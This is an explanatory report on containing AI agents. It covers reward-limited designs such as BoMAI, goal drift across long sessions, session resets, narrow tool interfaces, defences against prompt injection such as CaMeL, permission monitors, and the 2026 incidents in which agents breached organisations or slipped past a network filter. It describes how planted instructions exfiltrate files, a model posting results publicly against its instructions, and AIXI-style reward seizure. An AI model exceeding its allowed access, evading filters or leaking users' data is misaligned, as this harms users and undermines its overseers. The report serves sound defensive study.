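The operator is BoMAI's only route to the outside world, so the episode has to end when he leaves. Suppose instead that he could leave a 100-step episode at step 60 and come back to finish it. BoMAI might gain by persuading him to do something outside that would improve its last 40 rewards, such as fetching a program that always gives the maximum reward. Under the actual rules, those 40 rewards are already 0 by the time the door opens. Nothing that happens outside can raise them, so BoMAI has no reason to seek influence there. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious".

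*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) contrasts BoMAI with AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent, which maximises reward over its whole future. The paper argues that AIXI would probably work out that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. If it found a way to take control of that computer and keep people from interfering, it would do so.

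BoMAI remembers all its past episodes and learns from them. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that it turns to the mentor less and less, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Despite its full memory, it has no long-term aims, because it tries to maximise only the reward in its current episode.

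### Would the argument hold for a language-model agent?

BoMAI's objective covers only a single episode because its designers wrote that limit into the algorithm. Developers don't write a language model's aims directly. They reward certain behaviour during training, and the resulting agent may or may not be indifferent to everything after the current session.

The sealed room is an even worse match, since language-model agents can act on outside systems throughout a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model on a public benchmark. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only in a workplace chat, but it also posted them on a public site. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other competitors had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

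BoMAI's rewards are also final before its answers can affect anything outside. A developer who trains a language model on user ratings, or on whether its code kept working, gives rewards after the agent's actions have had time to influence them. The maintenance company could follow BoMAI's design by grading each proposed change before using it. But it would then have to base the grade on a prediction of how the change will perform on the live servers, rather than the actual result.

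BoMAI must also believe that outside influence is useless, but it learns its beliefs from experience. Cohen and colleagues noticed that BoMAI might suspect its reward is the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer, both theories fit the evidence equally well. But under the stored-number theory, BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the number.

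To close this gap, Cohen and colleagues made BoMAI more sceptical of theories that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. A theory that needs *ℓ* memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^*ℓ*, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a theory that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight, other things being equal. The proof assumes that the dangerous theories need extra cells because they have to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. The researchers' evidence for this is that the better programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, which is weak support for a claim about every accurate theory BoMAI could consider. A language model doesn't choose between explicit theories with weights like these, so the penalty couldn't be applied to one.

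Finally, the proof requires the true theory of the world to be among those BoMAI considers, so the design needs far more computation than any computer could provide. Even then, the proof shows only that BoMAI probably becomes unambitious eventually. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and that it would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Language models already know a great deal about the world before their first session, so they learn these things in the opposite order.

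An unambitious agent could still mislead or threaten the operator inside the room. BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this fixable by trial and error, since a later team of operators could ask for the best argument against an earlier answer. BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They think the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world after leaving, but that would also mean giving up whatever BoMAI produced in that episode.

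### Training that rewards later effects

Training can also produce behaviour that improves later performance, even when the objective measures only present performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems whose outputs change the inputs they later receive. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better or by making its users' tastes easier to predict, and a developer who rewards only accuracy rewards both.

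In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended partly on its own previous choice:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains the learner half a point immediately and loses it a full point in the next round. Always defecting therefore earns −½ per round, while always cooperating earns 0. The learner had no information about earlier rounds, and its entire policy was a single number, its chance of defecting. Because the training objective gave no weight to future rewards, the learner should have learned to defect.

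Learners trained with REINFORCE, a standard training method, nearly always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The outer loop copied cooperators because a learner that had been cooperating scored 0, while one that had been defecting scored −½.

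Another standard method, Q-learning, sometimes had the same result without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly experienced cooperating after cooperating or defecting after defecting. This could make the two choices look about equally good.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but the users' interests changed more, and the mix of users changed faster. The experiment shows that the training method can enlarge these changes when the measure of success stays the same. The researchers built the simulated users to be changeable, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a real product.

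Their remedy was to keep moving learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to another. This brought cooperation down to nearly its normal level in most versions of the simple test but didn't work well for the recommender.

The cooperating learners had a long-term aim only in the sense that they acted as if later rounds mattered, since a single number can't contain a plan. The experiments also used rounds of a game and simulated clicks rather than chat sessions. Still, they show that wiping a learner's memory doesn't remove the effects of long-term selection on its weights. If a company tried several versions of a chatbot and kept the one whose users came back most often over a month, it would be selecting for month-long effects even if every chat began with no memory of earlier ones.

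### Aims that change during a long session

A reset is more useful when the session has changed what the agent pursues. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in their *Technical Report* on goal drift, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's overall goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to pursue profit temporarily. The drift score measured how far the agent then fell short of its usual behaviour. If it normally put 80% of its available money into low-emission stocks but only 60% after pursuing profit, its score would be 0.2.

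All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted more after longer detours. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents generally drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly; for example, an agent might buy the right stocks but keep the wrong ones it already owned.

To check whether length alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with a single token repeated to fill the same space, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the agent's side of the conversation with meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant. If so, a fresh session helps mainly because it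 contains no earlier bad behaviour to copy. A summary describing that behaviour might bring back some of the drift.

Newer models resist goal drift better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put several of them in the same simulation, where emails and news reports pressed them to abandon their goal. All of them kept to it for 30 quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. With the transcript of that run in their context windows, many of them drifted too.

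Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. In the hardest test, most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell what GPT-4o mini had bought. The effect was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered fully. Menon and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their results may not apply to the latest models. The results still suggest that a reset can fail to remove drift if the next session starts with a transcript or detailed notes from the last one.

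Menon and colleagues also warn that a model that resists drift from its instructions may hold on to a harmful aim for longer. Agents have had trouble keeping any goal over a long session, which has limited their ability to pursue a deceptive one.

Safeguards can weaken over a long session as well. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. Microsoft had capped the length of Bing chats in 2023 because long ones caused similar trouble.

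The weakness persists. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training one of them to remember better kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that changes to ChatGPT improved safe responses in difficult long conversations by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many unsafe responses remain. But if training continues to strengthen safeguards in long sessions, developers will have less need to keep sessions short for this purpose.

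Fully separating sessions can be dangerous because it removes warnings from earlier chats. Someone might hint at wanting to hurt another person in one chat, then ask a question in the next that looks harmless without the hint. OpenAI now has a model write short safety notes that carry such warnings into later chats. ChatGPT uses them only for serious concerns and keeps them for a limited time. In tests with GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

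### What a reset removes

The value of frequent resets depends on how much of the risk builds up during a session and how much is there from the start. Suppose an agent's chance of a harmful action at each step is *a* + *b* × *t*, where *a* comes from its weights and *t* is the number of steps since the last reset. If it takes *N* steps in total and the harness resets it every *L* steps, the expected number of harmful actions is

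*N* × (*a* + *b* × (*L* − 1) / 2)

If *a* is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 1 in 100,000, an agent that works for 1,000 steps without a reset will take about 5.1 harmful actions on average. Resetting it every 50 steps reduces this to about 0.35, and every 10 steps to about 0.15. No reset schedule can reduce it below 0.1, because that part comes from the weights. Real risks won't follow such a simple formula, but they can have the same two parts.

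A reset reliably removes anything that existed only in the session's text, such as a planted instruction, a half-finished plan or a run of bad examples. But it won't reliably remove a plan that the model would form again from the same starting point. To get an agent that cares only about the current session, a developer has to change how they train it, including how they decide which versions to keep.

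## How much does a narrow interface restrict a capable system?

A narrow interface can restrict even a very capable system if someone can work out the worst outcome that any combination of permitted actions could cause. This is hard with many useful tools, which can do far more than their names suggest.

### Removing tools

Removing the command line, or shell, is an obvious first step, because the shell gives an agent access to nearly the whole computer. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, tried this with OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents. OpenClaw gives every session at least 15 tools, although an agent summarising a document used only one. Sidik and Rokach's system, AgentWarden, predicts the type of task from the user's first message and offers only the tools that type needs. This cut the number of tools for summarising by 73%. In a trial of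 500 tasks, AgentWarden also blocked all 70 attempts to use the command line.

These cuts did little to stop prompt injection. Sidik and Rokach tested AgentWarden on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, and plants hostile instructions in the material they read. Attacks succeeded in 90.3% of 949 cases without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it, probably because the attackers didn't need the missing tools. An agent that pays bills must have a tool for sending money, and an attacker can plant an instruction to send the money to someone else.

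Keeping the command line and checking each use of it is also difficult. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two control systems to agents that work through a shell, and tested them with five models. Neither clearly reduced the success of attacks, and one cut useful work by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Still, a control program can predict roughly what a request to a tool called "send email" will do, while a shell command could run almost any program.

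### How much can an agent do with ten actions?

Even a short menu allows an enormous number of courses of action. If an agent chooses from 10 actions 50 times, it can produce 10⁵⁰ different sequences. Picking one of them conveys

50 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166 bits

The oracle that could answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need 105 answers to convey as much information. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to check them all, so nobody can show that the agent is safe by testing every sequence.

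However, many sequences may have the same result. If the result depends only on how often the agent uses each action, not on the order, there are only about 12.6 billion possible results. The number of sequences also doesn't measure how harmful they are. An agent that can only show customers one of 1,000 help pages has 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 choices, but it can do little worse than waste people's time. It is much less dangerous than an agent with only one available action, if using that action once deletes the customer database.

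To trust an agent with a menu of actions, a developer needs a guarantee that holds for every sequence the agent could choose from it. The simplest way to get one is to have software enforce a rule at each step.

### A refund agent with a maximum loss

*Agent Safety is a Box*, by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a refund agent with a narrow interface. Amazon Web Services sells software for limiting agents in this way. The agent runs in a sealed-off environment and can act outside it only through a gateway, a program that provides the tools and checks each request. The gateway blocks any refund larger than what the customer paid and allows only one refund per order.

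If the company has 1,000 orders of $40 each, the most the agent can refund is

1,000 × $40 = $40,000

The agent can choose which orders to refund and how much to pay on each, down to the cent. This gives it more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ possible outcomes, far more than the ten-action menu allows, but none of them costs the company more than $40,000. The maximum is the same whether the model is confused, following planted instructions or trying to ruin the company, and a more capable model can't raise it. If 30 of the customers are owed a full refund, the agent can wrongly pay out at most $38,800.

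The company still has to decide whether it can afford this loss. With a million such orders, the maximum would be $40 million. A daily cap of $2,000 would slow the losses but would also delay legitimate refunds on any day when more than 50 customers were owed the full price.

Small changes to the rules can remove the maximum. In Brooker's sample code, the gateway allows any refund below 500. If that were the only rule and the amounts were in dollars, the agent could issue 10,000 refunds of $499, for a total of $4.99 million, and keep going. To enforce one refund per order, the gateway needs a record of past refunds that the agent can't change, so some part of the system has to keep information between sessions even if the agent doesn't.

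The two rules also cover only the money paid in refunds. The agent could still turn away customers who are owed a refund, pay others who aren't, or give people false information. Brooker is mainly concerned with agents' actions rather than their statements.

### Six designs against prompt injection

Refund losses are easy to cap because they add up one order at a time, but leaks are harder to limit because a single email can contain a whole customer list. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six designs for agents that handle documents and messages. The designs share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted material, that material should be unable to trigger a harmful action. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they deliberately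 sacrifice the agent's ability to do arbitrary tasks.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one or more actions from a fixed list and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a hostile request can affect the choice |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
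| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text; a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools | Change the information that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models, and the system then runs it | Change the data the program works with |
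| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context window once the model has acted on it | Affect that first action, but not the later reply |

The map-reduce design limits the harm a malicious file can do by restricting the answers a model can return. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among 200 files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file and returns only a yes or no for whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly included, but its author could get the same result by sending a fake invoice. If the models returned written summaries instead, planted instructions might get into a summary and reach the agent that sends the email.

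These designs work less well when the untrusted material contains instructions the agent needs. In the maintenance example, a quarantined model could read the release notes and report only whether an update fixes a security hole and whether it breaks older code. But release notes for difficult updates often explain how to change the code, and the agent couldn't follow that advice. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of existing dual-model systems.

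### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a working version of the code-then-execute design. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

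1. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A quarantined model with no tools reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address to show that it came from the email and can't be trusted automatically.
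5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the address against a security policy. If Bob's address is already on a trusted list, it sends the message. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The tags correct a weakness in the dual-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. Text planted in the email could trick that design's quarantined model into returning an attacker's address. The privileged model's plan wouldn't change, but the message would go to the wrong person. CaMeL's quarantined model can still return the wrong address, but the interpreter can refuse to use it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains that a planted instruction can't reach the planning model and can only change the value of a variable.

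Somebody has to write and update the security policies, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden. A policy that is too loose lets data leak, and if it is too strict, the system keeps asking the user for approval.

### What does CaMeL prevent, and what does it cost?

CaMeL has done well against planted instructions in most tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents and tested five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. For the most vulnerable model, GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

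The loss of useful work is much greater. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the five models' success rates by an average of 21.6 percentage points. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL for this comparison, which may have affected its score.

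Some companies may prefer a weaker defence that lets an agent complete more tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of a new set of attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. Another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. If an attacker could make ten attempts, each succeeding independently at these rates, the chance of at least one success would be 54% against PromptArmor and 22% against CaMeL.

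Most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks come from planning before seeing the data. A normal agent can look at a result and decide it needs another step, but a CaMeL agent can take that step only if its program already includes it. In some tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The main agent's program sometimes used the wrong records because it had no step for checking them.

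More capable models are better at planning ahead. In the professional tasks, CaMeL lowered success by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, compared with the average of 21.6. This kind of narrow interface may therefore lower success less as models improve.

### One action with many meanings

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They have very few kinds of action, but a single click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is under the pointer. CaMeL can apply a rule to a tool for sending email because that tool always does the same kind of thing. Foerster and colleagues point out that clicks have no fixed meaning, which makes such rules hard to apply.

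They adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planning model write a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These programs averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. The adapted system retained up to 57% of the leading models' performance when given five attempts at each task. A task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded, so in practice someone would have to recognise the successful one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed only 28% of the same tasks in a single attempt.

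An attacker can't add actions to the program but can mislead the agent about what is on the screen. For example, the agent may click an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the agent follows a branch that was already in its plan. They tried comparing the screen with the underlying web page and getting a second opinion from another model, but attacks still got past both checks.

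### Gaps between secure parts

CaMeL depends on its interpreter tagging everything that untrusted data has influenced. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies cases where the interpreter fails to do this. Suppose a program starts by setting an answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the answer stays "no" and the interpreter treats it as trusted, even though it depends on the email's contents. CaMeL has no formal proof that its tracking catches every such dependence.

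Connecting several secure agents can also create a vulnerability. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent then emailed the summary to an outsider as well as sending it to the colleague.

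They prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has the same weakness if at least one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their solution sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This stopped all the attacks in their tests, but on the professional tasks it lowered success by an average of 3.2 points more than CaMeL alone did. Dividing work among agents therefore creates new interfaces, and each needs its own protection.

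### When the model is the adversary

CaMeL and the six designs are meant to stop outsiders from misleading a model that is working for its user. CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan that the interpreter carries out. If that model were working against its operator, it could write a program that leaks a document, and only the security policies might stop it. Tests with planted instructions therefore provide little evidence about such a model. Some of the designs would still restrict a model like this. An action selector, for instance, can't do anything that isn't on its list.

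In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) account for the possibility that a model deliberately writes harmful code. In their system, an agent acts by writing short programs. A compiler, which is conventional software, checks each program before any of it runs and rejects the whole program if one line breaks the rules. In one example, a model writes a line that would subtract 50 from an account balance, followed by a line that contains an error. The compiler finds the error before the program runs, so the balance doesn't change.

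With an optional stricter check, a program can use a file or a network connection only if the surrounding software has given it permission. The researchers aim to limit what the model can do after planted text has influenced it, not to prevent the influence. LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 tasks on a benchmark for tool-using agents, about the same as an ordinary agent. This suggests that a strict boundary can be imposed with little loss of performance when developers know in advance which tools a task requires. A hostile model could still misuse the permissions it has, so somebody has to choose them carefully.

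### An approved address can do many things

Permissions often allow more than the person granting them realises. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can connect only to a list of approved internet addresses. The list includes Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could get Claude to send a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the transfer, as designed, because the files went to an approved address.

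Anthropic concluded that approving an address is better understood as granting a capability, because it gives the agent every function available there. It had previously thought of the list of approved addresses as a filter on where data could go. An agent with 20 approved addresses that each offer 50 functions effectively has 1,000 tools. Anthropic now checks where requests are going and whether requests to its own service belong to the user's session.

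An interface like this can also widen without anyone editing the list. A company can inspect a tool installed on its own computers and keep using the same version, but the owner of a remote service can change what that service does at any time. Anthropic advises treating remote tools from outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and trying them on fake data first.

The software that enforces the interface can also have faults. At Anthropic, the well-established isolation software was dependable, but the program the company wrote to check network addresses failed. A company that builds a narrow interface for its own needs will probably have to write some new enforcement software too.

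### Boundary failures in 2026

Developers can also be wrong about which systems an agent can reach, and its real interface includes the ones they didn't mean to provide. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally) had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

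On 20 September, after OpenAI had dealt with the Hugging Face incident, an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

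### Permitted actions in combination

Even when every permitted action is safe by itself, a combination can cause harm. Suppose the refund company also lets its agent correct mistakes in order records. A refund can't exceed the recorded price, but the agent could raise the recorded price of a $40 order to $40,000 and then refund it, so the $40,000 maximum for all 1,000 orders would no longer hold. The company could restore the maximum by having the gateway check each refund against payment records that the agent can't edit.

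Harmful combinations of actions get harder to find as the list of actions grows. With 10 actions, there are 90 ways to use two different ones in order and 720 ways to use three. With 50 actions, these numbers rise to 2,450 and 117,600. A more capable model is also likely to notice more harmful combinations, so a reviewer who has ruled out the obvious ones can't be sure that none are left.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary operating systems. Opening a file, connecting to a network and starting a program are harmless individually, but together they let an agent do nearly anything. An agent could also leak confidential information by reading it from an approved source, summarising it and putting it in an approved report.

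One proposed operating system requires each agent to declare beforehand what it needs to read, which tools it will use and where its results will go. The system then creates only the functions the declaration covers. It also labels data by its source and can block labelled data from reaching certain outputs, much as CaMeL does. Such a rule applies to every combination of actions without anyone having to list them. However, the proposal depends on keeping the functions specific enough that an agent can't combine them into general-purpose tools.

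The maintenance agent has only four tools, but one of them lets it propose any change to the code. A 200-line change with 40 characters per line can contain over 50,000 bits, compared with 166 for 50 choices from the ten-action menu. Another tool runs tests on a copy of the software, including the code the agent has just written, so the agent has something close to a command line inside that copy. This is safe only if the copy contains no customer data and has no connection to other systems, and if somebody checks each change before the company uses it.

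The company could narrow the interface further by letting the agent only choose among the published versions of each package. With 300 packages and 10 versions of each, its choices would convey about 1,000 bits in total. The agent might still choose a faulty or malicious version, but it couldn't add any code of its own to the web shop. It also couldn't have repaired the invoicing program on day 3, because that required code nobody had written yet.

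## What do the limits cost, and why are they loosened?

Limits on agents reduce the number of tasks they complete, make users wait longer and take effort to set up. Companies loosen them when customers object to these drawbacks, or when better models make wider access look acceptable. Researchers occasionally measure the lost tasks directly, as they did with CaMeL. Companies rarely accept a loss as large as the one from OpenAI's pause on tool use by its most capable models. Much of the evidence about the drawbacks comes from the limits that companies later relaxed.

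### Three products and their boundaries

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products, each for a different kind of user:

| Product | What contains Claude | What Claude can't do | What Anthropic later relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (claude.ai) | A container on Anthropic's servers, whose files last for one session | Keep a workspace or open files on the user's computer | Added memory between chats, then Cowork's functions in any chat |
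| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's own machine | Write outside the workspace or, by default, use the network | Replaced most requests for permission, first with the sandbox and then with an automatic check |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's desktop, with a folder the user chooses | See the computer's other files or its stored passwords | Moved the agent loop and some tools out of the virtual machine |

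The chat container takes some time to start, but it doesn't rely on the user to judge what Claude does. No code runs on the user's machine, so Anthropic's main concern was protecting its own servers and keeping customers' data apart. In exchange for this safety, users have to bring Claude whatever it needs. Anthropic loosened the limits around the container in September 2026, when it began making everything Cowork does available from any conversation on two of its paid plans (*Release notes*, 2026). A user can now ask a quick question and then hand over a large task without switching products.

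Anthropic designed Cowork for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a command is dangerous, so it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Nothing outside could authorize an exception, so neither a tired user nor a persuasive planted instruction could get a command to run outside the virtual machine.

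Under this design, Cowork's agent couldn't run if the virtual machine failed to start, so it couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine but kept running Claude's code inside it, which still restricts that code's access to files and the network. The company considers the loss of security minimal.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that give Claude extra tools, out of the virtual machine. Some had to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases, and updates to the virtual machine tended to break others. Anthropic now treats them like any other software users install and lets administrators decide which to allow. This seems a larger concession than moving the loop, because the virtual machine's limits don't apply to tools that run outside it.

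Cowork's reach has grown in other ways too. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview in which users can let Claude open files and click on whatever is on their screen. Since July, Cowork has also been able to run sessions on remote computers, so work continues after the user closes the laptop. Both changes remove an inconvenience that the original boundary caused.

### Fewer questions inside a firmer boundary

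A programming agent is of limited use without the developer's files, command line and network, so Anthropic at first let Claude Code read freely but made it ask before writing a file, running a command or going online. Developers can usually tell what a command will do, but within weeks they were paying less attention to the requests, and they approved about 93% of them.

Waiting for approval is also slow. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that under these rules a user can't start a large task and walk away. If a task involves 200 requests and the agent waits an average of two minutes for someone to notice each one, it will spend 6 hours and 40 minutes waiting. Some developers found the permission checks so tiresome that they turned them off altogether and lost the protection they provided.

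In October 2025 Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox for Claude Code. The agent could work inside it largely without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%. A reduction of that size would cut the 200 requests in the example to 32 and the waiting time to about an hour.

The sandbox gave Claude more freedom because it limited the damage a bad command could do. Without a sandbox, any command might damage anything the user's account can reach, so someone has to judge each one. The sandbox leaves the user to judge only requests to cross its boundary.

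A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. If an agent runs *n* commands, each with a probability *p* of going badly wrong and causing damage *D*, the expected loss is

*n* × *p* × *D*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000. If the agent could destroy a customer database worth $100,000, each command has an expected loss of $10. If it works on a copy and can ruin at most $500 of work, the expected loss is 5 cents. The company could then let it run 200 commands unsupervised for the same expected loss as one command without the boundary. This works only if the boundary actually limits *D*. It didn't when Cowork could send files to a stranger's account through an approved address.

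Sandboxing is also "safe but high-maintenance", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. The company therefore added auto mode, in which a model decides whether each action may go ahead. This monitor catches about 83% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. In a run of 1,000 commands, 10 of them overreaching, it would block about four harmless commands and let about two overreaching ones through.

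Later in 2026 auto mode became the default on most plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users were by then approving 97% of requests, and auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested. The approval rate alone doesn't show that auto mode is as good as manual review. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a user who approved 97% of them would refuse 30, which could include all 10. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though the teams that adopted it may already have been more productive.

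Experienced users had already moved away from checking every step. They let Claude proceed without asking permission about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic doubts that this kind of oversight will remain enough as agents write more ambitious commands and people supervise several agents at once.

### When the useful work is outside the boundary

Microsoft reached a similar view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Its engineers write that a person who must approve every meaningful action is "still operating the system one click at a time". They gave the agent a small virtual machine in which it can freely start programs and install software. The software that governs the agent runs outside that machine, and network access is blocked unless a rule allows it.

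The agent still has to log in to other systems to be useful, so Microsoft found a way for it to do so without holding any credentials worth stealing. The tools inside the virtual machine receive a stand-in that is useless by itself. When a request leaves, a program at the boundary swaps the stand-in for a real credential, but only for a single use, at one destination and for one approved operation.

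However, many of the agent's most valuable actions change live systems, and a boundary can't make those actions harmless without preventing them. Restarting a server may fix a fault or cause one, depending on which server it is and what is wrong with it. Microsoft currently lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change, and blocks deletions. It is building a separate guard that would let low-risk changes through without approval. A sandbox therefore allows much more freedom to agents whose work someone can check before it takes effect, such as those that write code, than to agents whose job is to change live systems.

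### Better models and wider access

Better models give companies another reason to loosen limits. If training cuts the chance of a harmful action to a tenth, a company can expand an agent's access until such an action could do ten times as much damage, without raising the expected loss. Anthropic describes a trade of this kind, in which its safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely while the damage a failure could do has grown with Claude's abilities and access. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, companies also give up more by not using them.

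By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company said this made its developers more productive. But in April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great, though it expects to release models of similar ability more widely as other organisations strengthen their defences.

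The worst case can get worse even when the expected loss stays constant. A $500 failure once in 10,000 commands has the same expected loss as a $5,000 failure once in 100,000, but a company might not survive a single loss that is large enough. The estimate of *p* also comes from past behaviour, so it is probably more accurate for honest mistakes, which happen often enough to count, than for a capable model that finds a route nobody has seen before.

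### Microsoft's cap on Bing chats

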